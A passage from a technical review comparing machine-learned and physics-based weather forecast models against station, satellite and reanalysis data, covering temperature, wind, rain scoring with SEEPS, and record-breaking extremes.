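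| Lead time | AIFS and Pangu-Weather against the operational analysis (°C) | Pangu-Weather's extra error | AIFS and Pangu-Weather against stations (°C) | Pangu-Weather's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.90 and 1.03 | 14% | 2.28 and 2.46 | 8% |
| 3 days | 1.07 and 1.49 | 39% | 2.42 and 2.73 | 13% |
| 5 days | 1.41 and 2.04 | 45% | 2.72 and 3.21 | 18% |
| 10 days | 2.58 and 3.28 | 27% | 4.16 and 4.74 | 14% |

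Large gaps like these remain when forecasts are scored against stations, but small ones can change sign. Microsoft's Aurora shared the lowest one-day temperature error against the operational analysis, at 0.84 °C, ahead of GraphCast at 0.89 °C. Against stations, GraphCast was ahead, at 2.33 °C to Aurora's 2.35 °C. Scoring at a different set of places can reverse a ranking like this, but added noise common to both models cannot.

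The selection of places also explains why this calculation underestimates the temperature error at long lead times. Most stations are on land, where temperatures vary more than over the sea. With a representativeness error of 2.14 °C, the calculation gives an error of 3.35 °C for AIFS at day ten, but the actual error was 4.16 °C. Wind errors are instead smaller at stations, probably because winds are weaker over land. AIFS's ten-day error for the west–east wind was 4.23 m/s over the whole globe but 3.17 m/s at stations.

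Forecasters can remove the constant part of the mismatch. If a station stands 300 metres below the average height of its grid box, a correction of 6.5 °C per kilometre makes its forecast 1.95 °C warmer. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues found that this correction helps coarse forecasts most, as one would expect, because coarse grids flatten the terrain more. Post-processing fitted to each station removes the rest of the constant part, including the effects of a nearby lake or a row of trees. The part that varies with the day's weather mostly remains.

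### FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather at stations

Ramavajjala and Mitra published one of the first large tests against weather stations. They used more than 700 million hourly station readings of temperature, humidity and wind from 2020 to compare the IFS with their own version of FourCastNet, an early learned model, for forecasts up to 48 hours ahead. FourCastNet had a lower error than the IFS for every variable they tested when scored against ERA5, but the two models performed almost identically against the stations in every region and at every lead time.

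The team changed the starting data as well as the ground truth, so the result does not isolate the effect of the ground truth. They started FourCastNet from ERA5's main analysis for the ERA5 test, but from the coarser average of ERA5's ensemble for the station test, to imitate the poorer starting data of a real forecasting service. FourCastNet may therefore have lost part of its lead because of the poorer starting data and part because of the switch to stations. The IFS forecasts also came on a 0.25-degree grid, which removes some of their local detail. FourCastNet is long outdated, but the test showed early on that a lead against ERA5 can vanish against stations.

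Pangu-Weather did better, roughly matching HRES on temperature at European stations in ECMWF's own test, which corrected the forecasts for station height.

Bremnes, Nipen and Seierstad (2023) of the Norwegian Meteorological Institute tested Pangu-Weather in more detail at 183 Norwegian stations in *Evaluation of forecasts by a global data-driven weather model*. They started Pangu-Weather from ERA5 and compared its forecasts for all of 2022, at lead times of 6 to 60 hours, with those of HRES, ENS and the regional physics-based ensemble MEPS, which covers northern Europe on a 2.5 km grid.

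MEPS was clearly best for both temperature and wind. Among the global models, Pangu-Weather had slightly lower absolute errors than HRES and ENS for temperature and slightly higher ones for wind. HRES and ENS, unlike Pangu-Weather, were too cold on average at these stations. When Bremnes and colleagues removed each station's average error, the gap between Pangu-Weather and HRES narrowed, so part of the temperature lead came from a difference in bias. All the global models forecast winds that were too weak and reproduced only about 70 percent of the observed variability. Their strongest wind of the year at each station was on average about 6 m/s below the strongest observed.

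The team then post-processed every forecast in the same way. They trained a neural network on 2021 data to predict a full probability distribution for the temperature or wind at a station from the raw forecast, the lead time, the time of year and the station's identity. Because the station's identity was an input, the network could learn, for example, that one site is usually 2 °C colder than the raw forecast.

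| | Temperature | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | MEPS clearly best, then Pangu-Weather slightly ahead of HRES and ENS | MEPS clearly best, then HRES and ENS slightly ahead of Pangu-Weather |
| Gain from post-processing | Up to about 50% for the global models, less for MEPS | Up to about 50% for ENS and 35% for MEPS |
| After post-processing | Smaller gaps, with MEPS still clearly ahead to about 42 hours | Smaller gaps, broadly the same order |

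Post-processing improved each model by far more than the gap between any two global models. It narrowed the gaps between the models because the coarser ones had larger systematic errors to remove, but it did not change their ranking. Pangu-Weather probably benefited somewhat from the later observations in ERA5, since its forecasts started at 00 UTC.

### Errors in India and northern Norway

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, studied seven learned models, mainly during the South Asian monsoon, but compared them with 458 weather stations in India for all of 2022. The models' mean absolute errors for temperature and wind were 15 to 45 percent higher against the stations than against ERA5.

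A physics-based forecast would also have larger errors at stations than against its own analysis, so this result does not show that learned models fail. Gupta and colleagues rank only the learned models. AIFS and Aurora were the most accurate for temperature, FourCastNet and GraphCast for west–east wind, and AIFS for south–north wind.

In India, the relative penalty for scoring against stations grew with lead time, until the errors against stations and against ERA5 differed by a factor of about two at 15 days. If the penalty were simply a representativeness error, it should shrink in relative terms as the forecast's own error grows. Biases that build up during a forecast, or that the models share with ERA5, could explain why it grew.

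Station data also reveal errors between a model's time steps. Most of these models give a value every six hours, and India's afternoon temperature peak falls between two of those times. For Delhi in May 2022, AIFS's six-hourly forecasts underestimated the highest temperatures by about 5 °C.

In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) compared wind forecasts from GraphCast, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and HRES at 12 stations among fjords and mountains. The forecasts covered 2016 to 2022, at lead times of 6 to 72 hours. Both learned models beat HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES was slightly ahead when scored against the stations.

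| Model | RMSE (m/s) | Average error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.89 | −1.21 |
| GraphCast | 2.94 | −1.26 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2.96 | −0.85 |

The gaps between models are about 2 percent. When the team resampled the stations to test how much the result depended on the choice of sites, only the gap between HRES and FourCastNet 3 was statistically significant. Errors varied far more between places than between models. GraphCast's error was below 1.8 m/s at Bardufoss, in a sheltered valley, and 5.15 m/s at Fakken, on a coastal ridge where the terrain channels strong winds.

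Chen, Uebbing and colleagues suspect that the low errors at Bardufoss are partly accidental. A coarse model treats the whole grid box as rough, mountainous ground, which slows its wind, and the real wind in the valley happens to be light too. A low error at a single station is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the local wind correctly.

The long test period also made it possible to check whether GraphCast, which was trained on data up to 2017, lost skill in later years. A direct comparison of 2016–2017 with the following five years found no significant change, although HRES's lead over GraphCast was significant in four of those five years and not in 2016 or 2017. HRES's errors also rose and fell from year to year along with those of the learned models.

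### ECMWF's two ensembles at 9,246 stations

The largest direct comparison of a learned and a physics-based ensemble at weather stations tested wind forecasts, and the physics-based ensemble's raw output scored better. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared the first operational version of AIFS ENS with ENS at 9,246 stations worldwide from 13 September to 30 November 2025, at lead times of 1 to 15 days. AIFS ENS had a CRPS about 4 percent higher than ENS at all lead times, and the absolute error of its median forecast was about 3 percent higher.

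Both raw ensembles also did worse than a climatology made from the latest 50 readings at each station, though the forecasts may still have been useful. An ensemble's spread covers the uncertainty about the weather in a grid box but not the difference between the box and the anemometer, so the members agreed too closely and the observed wind often fell outside their range. The climatology already included the local conditions because it was made from station readings.

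Kocsis and Baran corrected both ensembles with a standard method, ensemble model output statistics. It replaces the 50 members with a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at zero because wind speed cannot be negative. With *f̄* as the ensemble mean and *S*² as the variance of the members, the centre and variance of the bell curve are

$$\mu=a+b^2\bar f \qquad\qquad \sigma^2=c^2+d^2S^2$$

The method fits *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* separately for each station and lead time, by minimising the CRPS over the previous 60 days. The first two correct the wind speed, and *c* adds uncertainty missing from the ensemble. In an invented example, a sheltered station has *a* = −0.2 m/s and *b*² = 0.7, so an ensemble mean of 6 m/s becomes a forecast centred on 4 m/s. If the members have a variance of 0.25 m²/s², and the fit gives *c*² = 1 m²/s² and *d*² = 1, the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1.1 m/s.

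After this correction, both ensembles were significantly better than climatology up to day 11, and the gap between them almost closed. ENS was still significantly better than AIFS ENS up to day 4 and at day 15, while AIFS ENS was slightly but not significantly ahead from day 5 to day 12. A second correction method gave similar results, with a slightly larger lead for ENS. Much of ENS's 4 percent advantage therefore came from systematic error that a weather service would remove anyway.

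Kocsis and Baran's result seems to conflict with an earlier test by AIFS ENS's developers at ECMWF. In that test, from February to September 2024, AIFS ENS had a significantly lower CRPS for 10-metre wind than ENS in the tropics and the northern middle and high latitudes. Kocsis and Baran found that ENS was better at more stations than AIFS ENS in both regions. They point to differences in the periods, the stations and the grid spacing, which is 9 km for ENS and about 30 km for AIFS ENS.

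A change in the physics-based baseline probably matters too. Cycle 49r1 had improved ENS's wind forecasts by enough to turn a small deficit into a small lead. The upgrade cannot be the whole explanation, because ECMWF's more recent verification still showed AIFS ahead on wind.

The method of matching forecasts to stations may explain more. Kocsis and Baran used the forecast value at the grid point nearest each station. On a square grid, that point can be up to about 21 km away with 30 km spacing but only about 6 km with 9 km spacing. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues tested this choice on other models and found that the nearest point gave worse scores than a weighted average of the surrounding points, especially for coarser forecasts. The nearest-point method therefore probably worsened the scores of AIFS ENS more than those of ENS.

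The test covers one autumn, and ECMWF replaced both systems in May 2026. It is good evidence that the raw wind forecasts of the first AIFS ENS were not better at stations than those of ENS that season, but weaker evidence about the current versions.

### Do stations contradict the gridded results?

Representativeness error adds the same amount to both models' squared errors, so it can explain why a lead shrinks at stations but not why it reverses. When a learned model beats HRES against ERA5 but loses to it at stations, as in northern Norway, the most likely cause is that ERA5 favours models trained on it. Scoring against ERA5 penalises HRES for differences between ERA5 and its own analysis, while models trained on ERA5 avoid this penalty. Scoring against stations removes the penalty, but it also shifts the comparison to land and, in Norway, to steep terrain, where coarse models are weakest.

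The evidence that finer resolution improves forecasts is strongest in the first two days. MEPS, which has a 2.5 km grid, beat every global model in Norway, learned or physics-based, and kept its lead after post-processing. The evidence is less clear for the global models. Chen, Uebbing and colleagues used HRES on a 0.25-degree grid, so finer output cannot explain its small lead in their study, although running the model at 9 km may still have helped.

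Terrain height is a weak explanation for the difference between Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's models. Bremnes and colleagues were surprised that Pangu-Weather did not share the cold bias of HRES and ENS, because its terrain is about as coarse as theirs. Pangu-Weather may have learned the station corrections in ERA5's temperatures.

Developers can go further and train models directly on station readings. *WeatherReal* (2024), a benchmark built from two large station archives, recommends this as a prerequisite for forecasts that serve users well. WeatherNext 3's lead of up to 40 percent over raw ENS for temperature shows how much such training can help. That lead is much larger than those in the analysis-based comparisons, so scoring against stations can widen a gap as well as narrow it.

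WeatherNext 3's advantage for wind was only about 5 percent, and it came from the gridded output because the station component does not forecast wind. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues point out that wind readings are noisy, so the error is already high at short lead times and grows relatively little at longer ones. Given that noise, a 5 percent advantage probably means a larger improvement in the forecast of wind over the grid box.

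Weather services can combine learned and physics-based models. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) reports that IMPROVER, a post-processing system designed for physics-based forecasts, substantially improved forecasts from the learned model AIFS with no changes to the system's workflow. Blending AIFS with physics-based models then consistently improved both single-value and probability forecasts further. Blending can help only if the models make partly different errors, so a physics-based forecast that is slightly worse at a station can still improve the final forecast there.

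## Why the answer differs between temperature, wind, pressure and rain

At weather stations, learned models did well on temperature and less well on wind, even when the same model forecast both. Much of the difference comes from the variables themselves. Sea-level pressure varies smoothly over hundreds of kilometres and the analyses estimate it well, so the models rank in the same order in nearly every test. Rain falls in small patches and not at all on most days, and the data usually used as ground truth for it come largely from a model, so almost any choice in the test can change the ranking.

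### Pressure and temperature

Pressure depends on the weight of all the air above a place, so getting a patch of snow or forest wrong barely changes it. Its main patterns are highs and lows many hundreds of kilometres wide, which a few barometers can locate. Rasp and colleagues note that reanalyses tend to represent features this large well. Smoothing a forecast also does little to improve its score on patterns of this size, so RMSE, the potential CRPS and both of ECMWF's analyses give the same ranking.

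Pressure scores are less trustworthy over high ground, where sea-level pressure is calculated by assuming a temperature for air that would fill the space occupied by rock. For a plateau 3,000 metres high, assuming a temperature 2 °C higher lowers the result by nearly 3 hPa.

Temperature at 2 metres depends much more on the ground. Wet soil uses part of the sun's energy to evaporate water, while dry soil passes more of it to the air as heat. If that difference is 100 watts per square metre for six hours, and the heat spreads through the lowest kilometre of air, the air over the dry soil becomes about 1.8 °C warmer. Snow reflects sunlight by day and insulates the air from the warmer soil at night. ECMWF has to estimate these conditions from few observations and adjusts 2-metre temperature in a separate step, so its analyses are uncertain enough to affect the comparison. This is why the ranking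 of HRES and GraphCast for temperature changed with the analysis used as ground truth.

The models also use different information about the ground. Physics-based models carry soil moisture and snow forward from one step to the next. GraphCast receives the terrain height, a map of land and sea, and the incoming sunlight, but not soil moisture or snow (Lam et al.), so these can affect its forecast only through the state of the air. That may be one reason why HRES had lower temperature errors over many land areas. ECMWF has since narrowed this difference in inputs with a version of AIFS that forecasts the moisture and temperature of two soil layers and uses them as input for its next step (Moldovan, Pinnington et al., 2025, *AIFS 1.1.0*).

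### GraphCast's loss weights

The training objective, or loss, of a learned model determines which errors training prioritises. GraphCast's loss divides each squared error by the variance of that variable's usual six-hour changes and multiplies the result by a weight. Lam and colleagues gave 2-metre temperature a weight of 1.0, and the two wind components, pressure and rain 0.1 each. A temperature error as large as a typical six-hour change in temperature therefore adds ten times as much to the loss as the equivalent error in a wind component.

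GraphCast's lead over HRES was clearest on wind and pressure, even though temperature had a large weight in the loss. The team tuned the weights until performance was roughly comparable across variables, so the large weight may only mean that temperature was hard to learn. Wind and pressure near the ground also follow closely from wind and geopotential at the lowest pressure levels, which have substantial weights, so a low weight at the surface reduces their accuracy only a little. Rain has no such close substitute in the loss, so its accuracy may have dropped more. This is a guess, because the published experiments vary GraphCast's mesh and the length of its training chains, not these weights.

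Rain also gets little weight in AIFS, where Moldovan and colleagues used 0.025 for total rain and 1 for 2-metre temperature. They chose the weights by trial so that the variables the model takes back as input would contribute about equally. Rain is not one of these, since AIFS only outputs it.

### Why averaged wind components give too little wind

Most models forecast wind as a west–east component *u* and a south–north component *v*, which give a speed of √(*u*² + *v*²). Suppose a front will pass a town at some point in the afternoon, and the wind at 15 UTC is equally likely to be 10 m/s from the west (*u* = 10, *v* = 0) or from the south (*u* = 0, *v* = 10). The forecast that minimizes expected squared error in each component is *u* = 5 and *v* = 5. Neither component is biased, but the forecast speed is 7.1 m/s, while the real speed will be 10 m/s in either case.

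The shortfall depends on how uncertain the components are:

$$\bar u^2+\bar v^2=\overline{u^2+v^2}-\text{Var}(u)-\text{Var}(v)$$

The average of two equally likely 10 m/s winds has a speed of 9.8 m/s if their directions differ by 20 degrees, 8.7 m/s if they differ by 60 degrees, and 5 m/s if they differ by 120 degrees. Uncertainty about the direction grows with lead time, so this low bias in speed should grow too. For a wind farm, the relative error in power is larger than the error in speed, because the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed. A forecast of 8.7 m/s instead of 10 m/s implies about 35 percent less power.

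Averaging explains the growing low bias in wind speed that Rasp and colleagues found in GraphCast but not in Pangu-Weather. An older learned model by Ryan Keisler also had this bias, but the hybrid model NeuralGCM did not.

Training for both affected models minimised squared error over forecast chains of up to three days. Pangu-Weather's networks trained on single steps of at most 24 hours, over which the wind direction is less uncertain, so averaging over possible directions would have reduced their training error less. This explanation fits the evidence, but Rasp and colleagues did not test it.

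The bias does not affect the scores in the GraphCast paper, which scored each wind component separately, but it raises the RMSE of wind speed in WeatherBench 2. GraphCast led on wind speed by potential CRPS, which is unaffected by a constant shortfall. A user of the raw output still gets winds that are too light. A fixed correction for each station and lead time removes only the average part of the error, since the shortfall is largest on days when the direction is least certain. Ensembles are a better remedy, because a forecaster can calculate the speed in each member before averaging.

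### Why rain is hard to forecast and to score

Temperatures scatter fairly evenly around their average. Rain is skewed, with many dry days, some days with a few millimetres, and rare days that bring much of the total. Suppose a town has seven dry days in a ten-day period, two days with 3 mm of rain and one with 34 mm. The average is 4 mm, which fell on none of the days, and the median is zero.

Suppose rain averages 4 mm a day but most days are dry. Without further information, the forecast with the lowest squared error is 4 mm every day, and the forecast with the lowest absolute error is 0 mm every day. When the location of a shower is uncertain, a model trained on squared error tends towards the average, so it produces drizzle over a wide area and too little heavy rain.

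ERA5 is also a poor ground truth for rain. It does not assimilate rain directly, for instance from weather radar. Its rain comes from short runs of the IFS, whose grid is too coarse to resolve individual showers, so a parameterization estimates them. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it rains about twice as often in the tropics in ERA5 as in several satellite datasets, and at the wrong time of day. ERA5 also has 25 to 34 percent too little rain from the large thunderstorm complexes that bring more than half of tropical rain.

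Schmitt and colleagues compared ERA5 with IMERG, a global rain dataset that combines measurements from many satellites. Across Indonesia and the surrounding seas, the rainfall amount exceeded only 1 percent of the time was more than twice as high in IMERG as in ERA5. A model that imitates ERA5 perfectly would reproduce these errors.

Lam and colleagues left rain out of GraphCast's scorecard for this reason. Rasp and colleagues included it in WeatherBench 2 but described ERA5 rain as a "placeholder" for better data. They also scored HRES's rain against ERA5, because ECMWF's analysis has no rain totals. This puts HRES at a disadvantage on rain that it doesn't have on temperature, wind and pressure, which the benchmark scores against ECMWF's analysis.

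### The SEEPS score, step by step

WeatherBench 2 scores rain with the stable equitable error in probability space (SEEPS) to avoid rewarding forecasts of constant drizzle. SEEPS, which ECMWF also uses, compares categories of rain instead of amounts.

1. Count a day as dry if it has less than 0.25 mm of rain.
2. Divide the wet days into light and heavy, with a boundary for each place and time of year that makes light days twice as common as heavy ones in the long run.
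3. Sort every pair of forecast and outcome into a table of three rows (forecast dry, light or heavy) and three columns (dry, light or heavy in reality).
4. Give each pair a penalty that depends on *p*, the share of dry days at that place:

$$S=\begin{bmatrix}0&\frac{1}{2(1-p)}&\frac{2}{1-p}\\[4pt]\frac{1}{2p}&0&\frac{3}{2(1-p)}\\[4pt]\frac{1}{2p}+\frac{3}{4+2p}&\frac{3}{4+2p}&0\end{bmatrix}$$

5. Average the penalties over all days and then over the globe, weighted by area. Leave out places where fewer than 10 percent or more than 85 percent of days are dry.

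A perfect forecast scores 0. Charts often show one minus SEEPS, so that higher is better. In the town from the example, 70 percent of days are dry, 20 percent have light rain and 10 percent have heavy rain, which gives these penalties:

| | Dry in reality | Light rain in reality | Heavy rain in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry | 0 | 1.67 | 6.67 |
| Forecast light rain | 0.71 | 0 | 5.00 |
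| Forecast heavy rain | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0 |

Missing heavy rain carries by far the largest penalty because heavy rain is rare. The penalties are also set so that always forecasting the same category scores exactly 1. For example, always forecasting light rain is penalized on the seven dry days and the one heavy day, which gives (7 × 0.71 + 5.00)/10 ≈ 1.

The table below scores three forecasts for the ten days. The last forecast has the right amounts on the days with light rain, but it puts the 34 mm on a day that stays dry and predicts no rain on the day the heavy rain falls.

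| Forecast | RMSE (mm) | Mean absolute error (mm) | SEEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain on any day | 10.8 | **4.0** | 1.00 |
| 4 mm every day | **10.1** | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Heavy rain on the wrong day | 15.2 | 6.8 | **0.79** |

Each of the three scores ranks a different forecast best. Only SEEPS gives credit for the realistic forecast, but it still penalizes the misplaced rain heavily.

The same reversal occurred in WeatherBench 2, where HRES had the best rain forecasts by SEEPS but not by RMSE. It scored best on SEEPS even though the ground truth was ERA5, which the learned models had been trained on.

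That result does not hold everywhere. *A Comparison of AI Weather Prediction and Numerical Weather Prediction Models* (2025) reports that GraphCast beat both the IFS and the American GFS model on SEEPS and RMSE over the contiguous United States at one to seven days, measured against ERA5 and Stage IV, a US rain analysis. The physics-based models still had more realistic rain amounts, because GraphCast predicted light rain over too large an area and heavy rain over much too small an area. The two tests differ in region and in GraphCast's starting data, and it is unclear which of these changed the SEEPS ranking.

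### Learned rain forecasts against gauges, radar and satellites

Rain gauges give the most direct test. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compared GraphCast, started from GFS analyses, with HRRR, the regional US model with a 3 km grid. The study checked 973 forecasts, out to 48 hours, against six-hour rain totals at US weather stations from January 2022 to August 2024. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned this version on data up to 2021, so its training data did not include the test period.

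Because the grids are so different, the team compared the models in two ways. The first used the single grid point at each station. The second treated all the grid points in a rectangle around the station as an ensemble. A rectangle of 21 by 27 km contains 63 HRRR points but only one GraphCast point. A shower that HRRR puts 10 km from the gauge is a miss in the first comparison but raises the forecast chance of rain in the second.

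| | Single grid points | Areas of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| All rain amounts (CRPS) | HRRR ahead for 24 hours, then mixed | HRRR ahead at all lead times |
| Only amounts above the local 99th percentile | GraphCast ahead at all lead times | HRRR ahead only at short lead times |

GraphCast's win on heavy rain at single points is misleading, because the double penalty affects a detailed model most there. GraphCast predicted heavy amounts much less often than the gauges measured them, while HRRR's distribution matched the gauges closely. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since a 28 km grid box averages out a cloudburst over a single gauge. GraphCast's forecasts still contained useful information. After the team corrected both models' systematic errors, HRRR distinguished heavy rain from lighter rain better at six hours, but GraphCast was level or slightly ahead from 24 hours onwards.

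GraphCast is now an old model, and AIFS does better. *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right* (Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma, 2026) compared AIFS with the IFS, Germany's ICON and the US ensemble GEFS on a 1-degree grid from September 2024 to November 2025. AIFS had the most skill for rain at every lead time from one to ten days. At three days it explained 53 percent more of the day-to-day variance in rain than ICON, the next best. The main reference was JRA-3Q, a Japanese reanalysis, so neither AIFS nor the IFS was scored against its own centre's data. The ranking of the models was robust to the choice of reference, although the results for rain were more sensitive to it than those for temperature.

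That comparison used correlation, which doesn't show whether the amounts are too small, and AIFS's forecast rain did vary less and less as lead time increased. Moldovan and colleagues had found a related fault at European stations in 2023, where an earlier version of AIFS forecast amounts below 1 mm far too often and above 10 mm too rarely. It also produced negative rain, and in places more rain from showers than rain in total. The team added a final layer to the network that turns negative values into zero and calculates shower rain as a fraction of the total. Because the layer was present during training, the network no longer had to learn to output exactly zero on dry days, and most of the excess light rain disappeared.

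Such a fix cannot remove errors that AIFS learned from ERA5's rain, so several groups have trained on satellite rain data instead. In *Prithvi-Precip*, Pfreundschuh, Kummerow and colleagues (2026) trained the same network twice, once on rain from NASA's MERRA-2 reanalysis and once on rain from the satellite-based IMERG dataset. Each version scored best against the dataset it was trained on. Against gauge-corrected US weather radar, which neither version was trained on, the IMERG version scored better on every measure and at every lead time.

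The MERRA-2 version scored much better than the IMERG version when each was evaluated against its own training data, especially in the first 30 hours. This is probably because the same model produced both the reanalysis rain and the reanalysis state that starts the forecast, so the rain follows closely from that state. A learned model can score very well against reanalysis rain just by learning how the reanalysis model generates rain. Any lead in rain forecasts measured against ERA5, including the leads over HRES, therefore needs confirmation from gauges or radar.

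The same caution applies to a model that is trained on IMERG and scored against it. The final version of Prithvi-Precip, which also takes in raw satellite measurements, beat AIFS for about the first 40 hours when scored against IMERG. Against US radar, its lead was minimal and lasted 18 hours, and against 524 rain gauges in Brazil, it was small and lasted 12 hours.

Schmitt and colleagues retrained the ensemble version of AIFS on IMERG and called the result Laxmi. In 94 forecasts from 2024, scored against IMERG, Laxmi's CRPS for daily rain at day one was 19.3 percent lower than that of AIFS and 20.1 percent lower than that of ENS, so AIFS itself was only about 1 percent ahead of ENS. Laxmi's gain over AIFS shrank to 3.4 percent by day ten. Some of Laxmi's lead must come from learning IMERG's errors and then being scored against IMERG, and the results for Prithvi-Precip suggest that this share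 could be large.

Laxmi also produced more realistic amounts. Daily totals above 50 mm were 68 percent as frequent in its forecasts as in IMERG, compared with about 30 percent for AIFS and ENS. Above 100 mm, the figures were 38 percent for Laxmi and 17 percent for ENS. But Laxmi forecast no totals above 300 mm, while ENS forecast them about 10 percent as often as they occurred in IMERG. In ten tropical storms that struck India, Laxmi usually gave the best probabilities for 50 and 100 mm, but at 250 mm Laxmi and ENS were each best in five storms.

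### Rain in East Africa

Tropical rain is the hardest case for both kinds of model because it comes mostly from short-lived showers and thunderstorms. Cooper, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa*, tested forecasts out to seven days against IMERG over a region from Sudan to Tanzania. Averaged over the region, ECMWF's raw ensemble forecasts were worse than climatology after two to three days for 24-hour totals, and after less than one day for six-hour totals. The IFS tends to start showers too early in the day there, an error that daily totals partly hide. The raw forecasts of FuXi, GraphCast and GenCast were also poor, which the team links to the poor match between ERA5 and IMERG in the tropics.

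The team post-processed the forecasts with isotonic distributional regression, the method behind the potential CRPS, this time fitted to data from outside the test year. They also trained a neural network that turns each ECMWF forecast into as many as 1,000 realistic rain maps. After post-processing, the ECMWF ensemble, FuXi and GraphCast all beat climatology out to seven days, with similar CRPS.

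GraphCast was slightly ahead on the regional average because it did well over the Congo rainforest, Sudan and South Sudan. The ECMWF ensemble with the neural network was better in the densely populated parts of Kenya, Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda. GraphCast also did less well over mountains, possibly because of its coarse grid. Over the Indian Ocean, the differences between models were not robust, so the regional average partly reflects individual weather systems. IMERG also has faults in the region, and the team suspects it is wrong over swamps in South Sudan and Tanzania. For a forecaster in Nairobi, correcting the forecast matters far more than choosing among these models.

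### Weather that the models do not forecast

Two models can be compared only on variables that both forecast. Pangu-Weather does not forecast rain, so it is missing from every rain result above. GraphCast forecasts rain, but its five surface variables do not include wind gusts, cloud or visibility, which physics-based models routinely provide. The advantages reported for these learned models are therefore not evidence that they would be better for gale warnings based on gusts or for forecasting fog at an airport.

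Newer models predict more variables. AIFS 1.1.0, which ECMWF released in August 2025, added total cloud cover and cloud cover at three heights, wind at 100 metres for wind farms, sunlight and heat radiation reaching the ground, snowfall, and runoff from the land. Moldovan and colleagues chose these variables based on their usefulness, particularly to the energy sector, and on data availability. They did not add gusts or visibility.

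## Extreme and record-breaking weather

Extremes make up such a small part of a test year that a model could forecast all of them badly and still have the lowest global RMSE. Two studies scored the extremes of 2020 separately from the rest of the year. One found learned models competitive with HRES on heat, cold and strong wind, while the other found HRES clearly better on record-breaking weather. Later work suggests that much of the disagreement about temperature comes from how researchers picked the extreme days and which analysis they took as the truth. The evidence that HRES is better is stronger for record winds. Learned ensembles, which appeared later, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in most tests.

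### Two studies of 2020 with opposite results

*Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024) compared HRES with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on 702 forecasts. All three models started from the operational analysis, and ERA5 was the ground truth. For each region, the study pooled all of the year's values and treated the hottest, coldest and windiest 5 percent as extreme. It then repeated the test with the most extreme 1 percent, and with a separate threshold at each grid point.

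On the 5 percent extremes, GraphCast had a significantly lower global RMSE than HRES for heat, cold and wind at most lead times. Pangu-Weather was about level with HRES. The learned models did best in the tropics, while HRES was mostly ahead on heat in Europe, North America and East Asia. GraphCast's results for cold were noticeably worse on the coldest 1 percent, perhaps because more of those values come from Antarctica, where ERA5 is less reliable. The learned models also understated the extremes. In five-day forecasts for North America, their hottest values were about 2 °C too low.

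A pooled threshold partly selects for location rather than unusual weather. The hottest 5 percent of all temperatures on Earth include many ordinary summer afternoons in deserts, which appear thousands of times in a model's training data.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used a much stricter threshold for extremes. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, roughly the period the learned models were trained on. They counted any 2020 value beyond these limits as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

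| | Olivetti and Messori | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as extreme heat | Hottest 5% or 1% of the test year | Above the 1979–2017 record for the cell and month |
| How rare it is | 1 case in 20 or 100 | About 1 case in 1,100 |
| Grid | 1.5°, land and sea | 0.25°, land without Antarctica |
| Learned models start from | Operational analysis | ERA5 |
| Ground truth | ERA5 for every model | ERA5 for learned models, HRES's own analysis for HRES |
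| Result | GraphCast ahead, Pangu-Weather about level with HRES | HRES ahead |

When Zhang and colleagues scored forecasts over all days, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all the learned models beat it on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had a lower RMSE than the learned models at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in the first days and narrowed after day five. The learned models forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about as many as its own analysis contained.

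The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned models have a structural problem with weather outside their training range. The equations in a physics-based model have no such limit. The ranking stayed the same for 2018, for records defined by a 31-day window instead of a calendar month, and when the team kept only the largest record per month at each grid point.

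### The forecaster's dilemma

Both studies chose their extreme days based on the weather that actually occurred. Statisticians have shown that this rewards forecasters who predict extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose that summer temperatures in a town vary around 25 °C with a standard deviation of 3.7 °C. A forecaster predicts the average of the possible outcomes each day, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2.0 °C and no overall bias. On the hottest fifth of days, this forecast is on average 1.5 °C too low, even though the forecaster has done nothing wrong. Days end up among the hottest partly because they turned out warmer than anyone could have predicted, so selecting the hottest days also selects days when the forecast was too low. Adding 1.5 °C to every forecast would remove the average bias on the hottest days but make the forecasts 1.5 °C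 too warm overall.

| | Honest forecast | Same forecast plus 1.5 °C | Realistic single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE on all days (°C) | **2.0** | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Average error on the hottest fifth (°C) | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| RMSE on the hottest fifth (°C) | 2.3 | **1.8** | 3.1 |

The second forecast is worse over the whole summer but scores better on the hottest days, because scoring only those days leaves out its false alarms.

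The honest forecast also falls further short as the day gets hotter. In this example, it is 1.5 °C too low on average when the day is 5 °C hotter than usual, and 2.9 °C too low when the day is 10 °C hotter. So an error that grows with the margin by which a record is broken is not in itself evidence of a cap, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record*.

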